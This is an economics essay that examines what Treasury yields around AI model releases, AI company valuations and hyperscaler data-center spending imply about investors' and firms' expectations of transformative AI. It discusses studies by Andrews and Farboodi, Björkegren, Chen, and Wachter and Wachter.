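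Many things affect the level of rates, so changes around AI news are more informative. The latest version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, from July 2026, covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a new flagship model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025. Outside experts sometimes get a model early, so Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. Many of these periods overlap, so they used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the nearby releases, assuming that the effects add up.

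Yields fell, although the rule suggests that good AI news should raise them. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and inflation-protected yields fell too. Most of the movement began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it.

Yields often move by 10 basis points in a few weeks, so the authors checked how easily chance could produce this pattern. In a permutation test, they picked 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number per year as the real releases, and counted how often the random dates gave yield changes as extreme as the real ones. This test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random, which may not hold if a company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. Their time-shift test avoids this assumption by keeping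 the release dates fixed and sliding the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. However, it assumes yields behave in much the same way throughout the period, and it requires data long after each release, so they had to leave out releases after July 7, 2025.

They also separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts. Its users forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding conversation test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The table gives p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect.

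| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell reliably around the good news but showed no clear change around the bad news. In the shorter window, the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward the most tended to coincide with the largest falls in yields, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year inflation-protected bonds. Over the longer window, the correlation was much weaker and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that yields fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stayed down.

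Andrews and Farboodi tested how robust the result was. Leaving out any single release date made little difference, including March 14, 2023, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had other reasons to buy Treasury bonds. But without certain pairs or trios of dates, the result was no longer statistically significant. For longer maturities, it held up when they controlled for stock market volatility, the tone of the news and surprises in economic data, and when they drew the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

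The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, appeared in July 2025. The September 2025 version covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and its abstract attributed the falls to lower expected growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 version adds the 2025 releases, focuses on the Metaculus split and treats that explanation as one of several. It concludes only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

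### What falling yields could mean

If the interest-rate rule applies to the economy as a whole, yields can fall because people expect less growth, think extreme outcomes are less likely or feel less certain. Andrews and Farboodi found that rates for years more than a decade away fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release compared with other dates. The pattern across maturities showed no sign that uncertainty had changed, which leaves growth and extreme outcomes. If growth explains the whole fall and γ is 2, investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by half of 0.098, or 0.049 points, per release. If extreme outcomes explain it all, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by the full 0.098 points.

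Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 percentage points in the expected yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both totals are hard to believe. The first would remove most of the US economy's normal growth. For the second, unless other news kept raising their estimate between releases, investors in late 2022 must have seen at least a 2.93 percent yearly chance of extinction or limitless wealth, which comes to about 59 percent over 30 years. It is also strange that evidence of faster progress would make people expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

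Andrews and Farboodi can partly test the explanation based on extremes by comparing the price of an ordinary Treasury bond with that of an inflation-protected one that matures on the same day. Both bonds would be equally useless after extinction or amid unlimited abundance, so a change in the chance of either outcome should move both prices in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. For longer maturities, the ratio rose around releases, so a change in the chance of these extremes cannot be the only cause.

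#### Who gets the gains

Other explanations allow yields to fall while investors expect faster growth. In a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2 percent to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds get little of the gains, and their wages may lose value, so they expect to be poorer and save more, which pushes the rate down. If this is right, low rates don't show that investors doubt AGI is near, because yields could be just as low if investors fully expected it.

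The result depends heavily on what else the model includes. A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) modeled households competing to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, and found that this competition could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. The two models produce opposite results, and bond yields alone can't show which is more accurate.

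Ricardo Caballero's explanation, as Andrews and Farboodi present it, also starts with the rich. Households save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. When AI raises the value of what they own, they save more, which lowers interest rates. Lower rates then help keep AI share prices and investment high. This account is more optimistic than Maresca's because everyone's consumption can rise.

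Both explanations would be more convincing if shareholders had visibly become richer when new models came out. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around either good or bad releases. But share prices vary so much that a modest gain could have gone undetected.

#### Safer government debt

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) starts from the government's budget. A Treasury bond is worth more if the government will have more money to repay it, and faster growth raises tax revenue far more than spending. Growth pushes people into higher tax brackets. Medicare costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, and once someone starts receiving Social Security, their payments rise with prices, not wages. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower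 for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending.

Faster growth has the opposite effect. The paper projects the budget over 30 years and lets interest rates rise along with growth, in line with the rule. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth still increases the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, on a market value of about $32 trillion. By the paper's calculation, this would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. With an extra half a percentage point of growth, debt would level off near 124 percent of GDP instead of reaching 172 percent by 2055.

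The post's figures are inconsistent. It puts the wider deficit from slower growth at $388 billion, although its revenue and spending figures imply $529 billion, and it gives the effect on yields as both 101 and 70 basis points. But the explanation does not need precise numbers. In the paper's data, 10-year yields fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. If each extra tenth of a point of expected growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, investors would only have to raise their growth forecast by a little over a hundredth of a point per release. That is much easier to believe than a cut of 0.049 points.

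The explanation also fits the experts' view that deficits drove yields up in 2026, since investors who worry about the debt have reason to welcome anything that would help pay it. But they would need to trust Congress to use the money for that purpose. Kung and his coauthors note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 soon used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Andrews and Farboodi's other data do not support the idea that yields fell because Treasury bonds became safer. If the bonds had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but its price showed no strong pattern around releases. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened, since only the government would have become safer, but it did not widen around good news. Neither test is conclusive. The US borrows in dollars, so it is more likely to let inflation reduce its debts than to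 default, and default insurance does not pay for that. But yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Around good news they fell most at short maturities, whereas concern about the budget decades from now ought to affect long bonds more.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters' estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good releases and 0.5 points around the bad ones. Most of the rise came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters have considered human-level AI before 2040 nearly certain since late 2023.

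### The opposite result for open models

The flagship models of all four companies in the main sample were closed models, whose workings are private. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) added these to the 2025 version of the study, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Fifteen trading days after a release, 30-year yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points if the model was closed and risen by 11 to 15 if it was open. When both kinds were combined, the effect was close to zero.

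This makes the size of the effect much less puzzling. The releases covered in the 2025 version seemed to have lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, which is large compared with the average yield of about 4.25 percent. If open releases pushed yields back up, investors' overall expectations may hardly have changed.

The rise in yields after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones. In one of Björkegren's checks, which used medians and random dates, most of the rise was within the range that chance could produce. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, most of them open, yields still fell around good news, though with weaker statistical support. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. His sample ended in August 2025, before several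 of the releases in the newer study.

Open and closed models use much the same technology, so if investors simply believed that AI will speed up growth, yields should move in the same direction for both. Open models tend to be less advanced, and many are Chinese, but neither difference explained the result. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will profit, or that open models lead many more companies to borrow and invest. The first idea fits Maresca's and Caballero's explanations, which depend on gains going to a wealthy few, as they might if a handful of companies controlled the best models. It fits the fiscal explanation less well, because the government can tax growth from either kind of model.

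## Share prices: what AI valuations assume

A share is a claim on one company's profits, so share prices should be a more direct guide than bond yields to who investors expect to gain from AI. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In October they made up 48.68 percent of the index's value. Of the past booms he compared, only the nineteenth-century railroads made up more of the market.

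That figure probably overstates how much of the market depends on AI. It dates from a few days after AI shares peaked on October 6, when they were more than 500 percent above their level at ChatGPT's release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). Bianco's list includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. It also counts the whole value of each company, including the part that comes from products unrelated to AI.

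A simpler measure gives a similar picture. Carlson (2026) notes in *It's a Concentrated World* that the ten largest companies made up almost 40 percent of the index in September, up from 17 percent in 2015. He first wrote about worries about concentration in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the increase. Carlson is not alarmed, because research he cites found above-average returns when concentration was rising. That result is partly arithmetic, since large companies that do well raise both the index and their own share of it. The same research found below-average returns when concentration was falling.

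### Profits already earned

Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest share sale ever. It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). On December 1 the shares traded above $110, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that price, the company was worth about $2 trillion.

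Investors valued OpenAI, which is still private, at $852 billion in March, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). The company then discussed a valuation of $1.4 trillion before lowering that to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured about $11 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

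The table sets these values beside each company's latest quarterly revenue, multiplied by four to give a yearly rate.

| Company | Value | Latest quarterly revenue | Value divided by yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion (November 19) | $115.8 billion | 8 |
| Anthropic | about $2 trillion (December 1) | $17 billion | 29 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (target) | $10 billion | 31 |

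Investors do not need to expect AGI to justify Nvidia's share price. The company reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, or $261 billion at a yearly rate, so its shares cost about 14 times its profits. Someone who bought the whole company at that price would earn about 7 percent a year even if profits never grew again. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) reports that Nvidia's shares cost more than 50 times its profits in late 2025. That ratio probably used a full year of past profits, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is still large. Nvidia's revenue doubled over the year while its market value fell from $5 trillion to $3.6 trillion.

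Investors seem to doubt that such profits can last. Luria, the stock analyst, had told Roytburg after the previous quarter's results, "They're so good that nobody believes it can continue." Nvidia also has legal trouble. The economist Dean Baker says it sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Chinese front companies (Baker (2026), *The AI Bubble*). On December 4 its shares led the market down after a report that it was delaying its quarterly filing (The Straits Times (2026), *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*). Nvidia's profits also depend on its customers' spending, which may in turn depend on a belief in AGI.

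OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter. EconoTimes puts OpenAI's loss at 24 times Anthropic's, though differences in accounting make the comparison rough. Almost all of their value therefore depends on future profits. Suppose Anthropic's investors want a return of 12 percent a year. A company worth $2 trillion today would have to be worth about $3.5 trillion after five years. If it were then valued at 20 times its annual profit, it would need to earn $176 billion a year, about two thirds of what Nvidia earns now. At a 30 percent profit margin, that would require annual revenue of $587 billion, almost nine times the present rate.

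Reaching that would require extraordinary growth, but not AGI. An AI that is a very good programmer and office assistant might be enough if it were sold to most large companies with little competition. An investor can pay $110 for an Anthropic share without having an opinion about AGI.

### The growth rate implied by the index

For the market as a whole, a standard formula turns the price into a growth rate. Let D be next year's dividend, g the rate at which dividends grow and k the yearly return that investors require for holding shares. The price is the present value of all future dividends:

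P = D / (1 + k) + D(1 + g) / (1 + k)² + D(1 + g)² / (1 + k)³ + …

If k is greater than g, this endless sum comes to D / (k − g), so

P / D = 1 / (k − g)

In May, Wachter and Wachter (2026) applied the formula to the S&P 500 in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The index then cost about 94 times its dividends, a dividend yield of 1.06 percent. For the required return, they added 5 points for the risk of owning shares to the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds, for a total of nearly 8 percent. Subtracting the dividend yield leaves permanent growth of about 7 percent a year after inflation.

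Dividends cannot grow at that rate forever. Over a century they would grow more than 800-fold, while an economy growing at 2 percent a year would grow about sevenfold. A more realistic assumption is that dividends grow quickly for ten years and then at 2 percent. The table shows the growth that a ratio of 94 implies under each assumption, for several required returns.

| Required return, after inflation | Growth, if constant forever | Growth for ten years, if 2 percent afterward |
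|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.9% | 9% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 15% |
| 6% | 4.9% | 19% |
| 8% | 6.9% | 25% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 31% |

This estimate depends on the required return, which nobody can observe. Bond yields show the risk-free part, but the 5 percentage points added for risk are an assumption. If investors accept 2 points instead, the required return is below 5 percent and the implied permanent growth rate is below 4 percent, which is still fast but far slower than growth in an AI takeoff. Dividends also understate what shareholders receive, since companies pay out a lot through share buybacks. If buybacks were as large as dividends, the required growth in total profits would fall by about another percentage point.

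Another reason not to read 7 percent as a forecast of AGI is that the ratio of 94 implies only the gap between the required return and growth, about one percentage point. Both rates could be high or both low. By the rule that ties interest rates to growth, an economy growing at 7 percent would have safe real rates of about 8 percent, not 2.7. Adding 5 points for risk would raise the required return to 13 percent, and the same share prices would then imply growth of 12 percent.

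When the gap between the required return and growth is this small, a slight change in either moves share prices a lot. If growth stays at 6.9 percent and the required return rises from 8 to 9 percent, the ratio falls from 94 to about 48, and share prices roughly halve.

### Why AGI could lower share prices

If a company's profits grow 5 percent a year and investors require an 8 percent return, its shares cost 33 times its yearly payout. If AGI raised economic growth by 7 points and the required return rose equally, the shares would still cost 33 times the payout, provided the company's profits also grew 7 points faster. If profits grew only 4 points faster, investors would require 15 percent while profits grew 9 percent, and the shares would cost about 17 times the payout. The shares would lose half their value even though profits were growing almost twice as fast as before.

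Competition is the most likely reason for profits to lag behind the economy. Halperin suggested to Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic could end up "kind of like Uber and Lyft", earning money but never as profitable as Google or Apple. AI can also take customers from the companies that build it. In late October, Alphabet reported slower growth in search advertising, partly because people were putting questions to its own AI mode. Its shares fell 13 percent on their worst day on record, as Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. The next day Intel lost 29 percent after it forecast a long slump in sales of personal computers. Demand from AI data centers had made memory chips very expensive.

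Governments could also take a large part of the gains through taxes, price controls or outright ownership. They would be most tempted to do so if AGI made a few companies immensely rich while many people lost their jobs, which is when the shares would otherwise pay off. Political risk already seems to matter to investors. After midterm voters backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak (Stanciuc 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Halperin pointed out that fear of disaster or cyberattacks could also make investors sell shares and buy Treasury bonds and gold.

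The market's mixed response to Huang's "AGI has arrived" is therefore unsurprising. On the first trading day after his post, shares in CoreWeave, an indebted company that rents out computing power, rose 15 percent. SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a large stake in OpenAI, rose 2 percent, while Nvidia fell 2 percent. When Huang said on Fridman's podcast in March that AGI was here, Nvidia fell 0.3 percent.

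Luria thinks investors were reacting to OpenAI's new model. In Luria's account, the companies that depend most on OpenAI gained because it had retaken the technical lead for the first time in about a year, and traders sold Nvidia to raise cash to buy CoreWeave. This explains the pattern better than a change of mind about AGI, because news that AGI had arrived should have affected far more companies than OpenAI's partners. Investors may also have already expected AGI and had nothing new to price in. But one day's movement in three shares is weak evidence, and Andrews and Farboodi's larger sample of model releases showed no clear movement in Nvidia or the S&P 500.

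### AI shares as insurance

AI share prices might even be high because investors fear AI. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors buy AI shares to protect themselves against being displaced by AI. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper after its preface. They worked from his page-and-a-half outline, and other agents tested the drafts.

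In the model, an ordinary household can buy listed shares but not founders' stakes or companies that do not exist yet. Each year, a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity, occurs with probability p. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs.

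The model uses the same satisfaction function as the interest-rate rule, with γ at 4, so after a 25 percent loss an extra dollar is worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, times as much as before. AI shares pay the most in that situation, so the household will pay a high price for them even though the situation itself is bad for it, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance.

If Γ is the factor by which a company's dividends grow in a singularity, and ξ is the chance that the singularity kills everyone, the ratio of price to dividend is

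P / D = A / (1 − A), where A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 0.75^(−γ) × Γ]

β again measures patience, here 0.96, and g is ordinary growth of 2 percent. With p at 1 percent and no risk of extinction, other companies' shares cost 13.3 times their dividends. For AI shares this formula is only an approximation, and a poor one. It gives about 76, because it assumes that AI shares will be just as good a hedge after the first singularity. The exact calculation, which Chen's paper also reports, gives 26.5, twice the ratio for other shares.

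| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A higher risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares, because the insurance they provide has no value if nobody survives to use it. A promise that the government would tax the winners and compensate everyone else also lowers the price, because households would then need less insurance.

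The logic is sound, and it means that high prices need not reflect optimism, but it may not describe real investors. The paper's evidence is that the Nasdaq has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which faster profit growth could explain just as well, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's ratios are far below the 94 that investors were paying for the whole index. Nvidia, at 14 times its profits, hardly looks like a share that frightened households are overpaying for.

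Chen writes in his preface that the AI agents produced a mostly complete draft in about five rounds, but missed relevant papers, made small mathematical errors and failed to notice that one of the propositions he had asked for was false as stated. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development, so the share-price result does not depend on it.

In the model, AI shares lose most of their extra value once households can buy stakes in the private companies whose AI would displace them. Anthropic's listing in November is a partial test, since it opened one of the most important of these companies to households. If the insurance motive is strong, listed AI shares should lose some of their premium as more labs go public. AI shares fell that month, but too much else happened for the fall to count as confirmation.

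### The case for a bubble

Most economists define a bubble as the part of a price that expected profits cannot justify. Wang and Chen (a different Chen) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) why bubbles are hard to establish. Any test has to assume a profit forecast and the return investors require, so a share may look too expensive only because those assumptions are wrong. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places, such as highly valued private labs and applications with thin profits, while the largest chip and cloud companies have real earnings.

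In November 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that generative AI would bring the owners of US capital future income with a present value of $8 trillion, within a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). AI-related companies had already gained more than $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT's release, so the market had priced in the best outcome in that range.

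The analysts named two mistakes that could lead investors to pay too much. Investors may price every company as if it will win, although each dollar Nvidia earns is a cost to the companies that buy its chips. They may also assume that early profits will last, although competition usually reduces them. Goldman's strategists still thought valuations had not reached bubble levels.

Its estimate assumed that AI would eventually raise US output by about 15 percent, a large gain but far less than people expect from AGI. Valuations above $8 trillion could therefore mean that investors were overpaying, or that they saw some chance of a much bigger change. For example, a 20 percent chance of AI being worth $63 trillion to shareholders, and an 80 percent chance of it being worth $8 trillion, would justify a valuation of $19 trillion. At the time of the estimate, the three largest private labs were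 together worth almost $1 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI alone are now worth about $3.2 trillion, if OpenAI gets the valuation it is seeking.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, was sure that the AI boom was a bubble. In a December 2025 paper, he cited the Shiller ratio, which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. It had passed 40, close to its record of 44 in December 1999. The ratio has exceeded 30 in only six periods since 1871, and share prices fell sharply after the first five, by between 20 percent and the Great Depression's 89 percent. But it is a poor guide to when prices will fall, since it had already been above 30 for nearly two years when Storm wrote. His own figures also weaken the comparison with past manias. AI-related companies had produced over 70 percent of the S&P 500's price gains since ChatGPT's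 release, but also nearly 80 percent of its profit growth.

Besides citing ratios, Storm predicted that AI revenue would never cover the cost of data centers, that chips bought with borrowed money would soon be obsolete, that shortages of power and workers would delay construction, and that building ever larger models would not lead to AGI. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* claims that the whole boom depends on achieving superintelligence by about 2028. It compares OpenAI with Uber, whose investors sought huge profits from a public share sale despite $33 billion in losses. It also asks why users who paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions.

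Customer spending has largely answered that. Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $108 billion. The essay used OpenAI's revenue as a stand-in for the whole industry's, but Anthropic now takes in more than OpenAI, and its typical customer spends about nine times as much as a year ago. Both Storm and American Affairs also argued that language models could not become much better at reasoning. The rise in FrontierMath scores since then is strong evidence against that. Their remaining argument is about profit, and the evidence there is mixed. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from late September to the end of November, and the company is still losing a lot of money.

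Investors who thought the boom was safe have had a bad autumn too. Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* (2026) attributed the end of what it called the "no-brainer" era of investing to an election-night reversal and a spy scandal. ABC News noted that Anthropic went ahead with its share sale despite fears of a bubble, which the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund have warned about. Four days after the sale, Baker wrote that the bubble was deflating fast, which he considered good news because a later collapse would do more damage. He said a partial recovery was possible, and by December 1 AI shares were rising again, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the Nasdaq fell 2.36 percent.

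These swings fit poorly with the idea that belief in AGI sets the price of AI shares. On November 10, in the middle of the sell-off, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to a much earlier date. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, around the time a large-company index added them. Expectations of AGI may help explain why investors value an unprofitable company in the trillions, but those expectations are very unlikely to have grown by a third in a week.

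## Spending on data centers: what companies' investment reveals

A company can't undo building a data center as easily as an investor who changes their mind about AI can sell shares, so its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) is harder to dismiss as talk. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest owners of cloud data centers. The table compares the 2025 figures that Wachter and Wachter took from company filings with the latest forecasts for 2026, most of which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX* after the October earnings calls.

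| Company | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $220 billion | $285 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | $255 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $170 billion | $250 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | $195 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Total | $381 billion | $785–805 billion | $1,090 billion |

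The 2025 figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that ended by the middle of 2025, which makes their growth look somewhat faster than it was. No company has published a figure for 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 column and Oracle's 2026 figure in June from signed contracts, leases and recent growth. In October, Amazon told analysts it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase.

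The five companies spent $155 billion in all of 2022, and the largest four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter. The 2026 total equals about 2.5 percent of US GDP, although some of the data centers are abroad. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s.

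Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment produced about a fifth of US growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 (0.44 of 2.2 percentage points). The estimate probably overstates AI investment's contribution. GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports, and most advanced chips come from Asia. The five companies' spending rose by $155 billion in 2025, about 0.5 percent of GDP. That is close to the whole estimated contribution, so the estimate seems to subtract little for imported equipment. If half of the extra spending went on imports, the contribution would be closer to a tenth of growth than a fifth.

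### Where the money comes from

The largest companies used to pay for most of their data centers out of their own earnings, but they are becoming less able to do so. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Amazon's yearly figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Their sales are still growing quickly. Meta's revenue rose 26 percent in the third quarter, but its capital expenditure nearly doubled, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

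AI companies fill part of the gap by borrowing, and had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August. In February, Oracle announced plans to raise $50 billion by selling debt and shares, and it raised $30 billion of that within days.

The companies have also promised far more than they have spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies over the coming years, up from $332 billion in March. It had another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun. Its revenue is about $500 billion a year. By March, Alphabet had also pledged more than $70 billion of support for other companies' data centers and power supplies, much of which it will owe only if those companies cannot pay. Meta is contributing a fifth of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished buildings,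 so most of the construction cost may never appear in its capital expenditure.

Suppliers and customers finance each other too. Equipment makers, chiefly Nvidia, let the data center company CoreWeave pay later for chips, and this credit grew more than twelvefold in 2025. Under Oracle's largest AI contracts, customers pay in advance for chips or bring their own. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI and owns part of it. That stake cost Microsoft $3.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). These arrangements are legal and common in other industries, but they make orders a less reliable sign of final demand because suppliers finance some of the purchases.

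### How spending implies a productivity gain

Wachter and Wachter try to infer what the companies must believe to spend this much. They start by observing that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending. A sensible company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its loss of value and the return investors require. In their model, AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value a year and investors require 15 percent after inflation, so every dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year.

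Extra servers earn less than earlier ones, since a company puts the first ones to the best use. A company that suddenly wants several times as many must therefore think that each has become more productive. Otherwise, the additional servers would lose money. In the model, output Y depends on equipment K and productivity z:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

α is capital's share of income, which they set at one third. The most profitable amount of equipment is then

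K* = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

where r is the required return and δ is the yearly loss of value. If productivity doubles, the best amount of equipment doubles as well. The second factor cancels out when comparing the amounts before and after a jump in productivity, as long as r and δ do not change, so the comparison doesn't depend on the exact return that investors require.

The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that in 2022 the companies were only replacing equipment that had worn out. If $155 billion replaced a quarter of it, all of it was worth $620 billion. Productivity then jumps by some factor m, and the companies want $620 billion × m of equipment. In the first year they buy the difference between that amount and the 75 percent of the old equipment that is left, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new total. Their spending for 2024 through 2027, including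 the estimate for 2027, is $2,452 billion, so in billions of dollars

620 × (m − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m = 2,452

which gives m ≈ 2.7.

This 2.7-fold gain applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3 percent of US output before the boom, so it increases the output of the whole economy by about 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter also assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and a separate 50 percent chance of one in 2030.

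| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Later AI investment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

These gains would come on top of ordinary growth. Only the first row is based on the companies' spending. The other two assume further jumps of the same size, with probabilities the authors chose because forecasts of AI vary so widely. The 58 percent is therefore an assumption, not something the companies' investments reveal.

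The moderate scenario also falls far short of AGI. It adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth through 2030, which would be excellent for an ordinary technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter read this as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump, so a company that was sure of that outcome should want roughly 22 times as much equipment. No company is building on that scale, but chip factories and power companies could not supply it anyway, so the shortfall is only weak evidence that the companies doubt Amodei.

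The factor of 2.7 would fall only to 2.4 if spending in 2027 merely matched the $755 billion that the authors expected for 2026. The estimate's weak point is the assumption that the executives spending the money sincerely expect it to pay off, and for the reason assumed in the model.

### Customers, rivals and cheap money

Executives at the cloud companies mostly talk about customers. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of companies' "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Andy Jassy of Amazon called the spending "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that the company's cloud business could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald found that the word "superintelligence"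 never came up on the Amazon or Alphabet calls.

People who run AI labs talk differently. Amodei has said the industry could be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, predicted in May that AI would be more intelligent than all of humanity combined within five years. He also thought the economy would probably double in size in five or six years. Meta falls in between. It calls its AI division Superintelligence Labs, but it most recently told investors that its Muse models would cost less than a tenth as much to run within a year and then become profitable.

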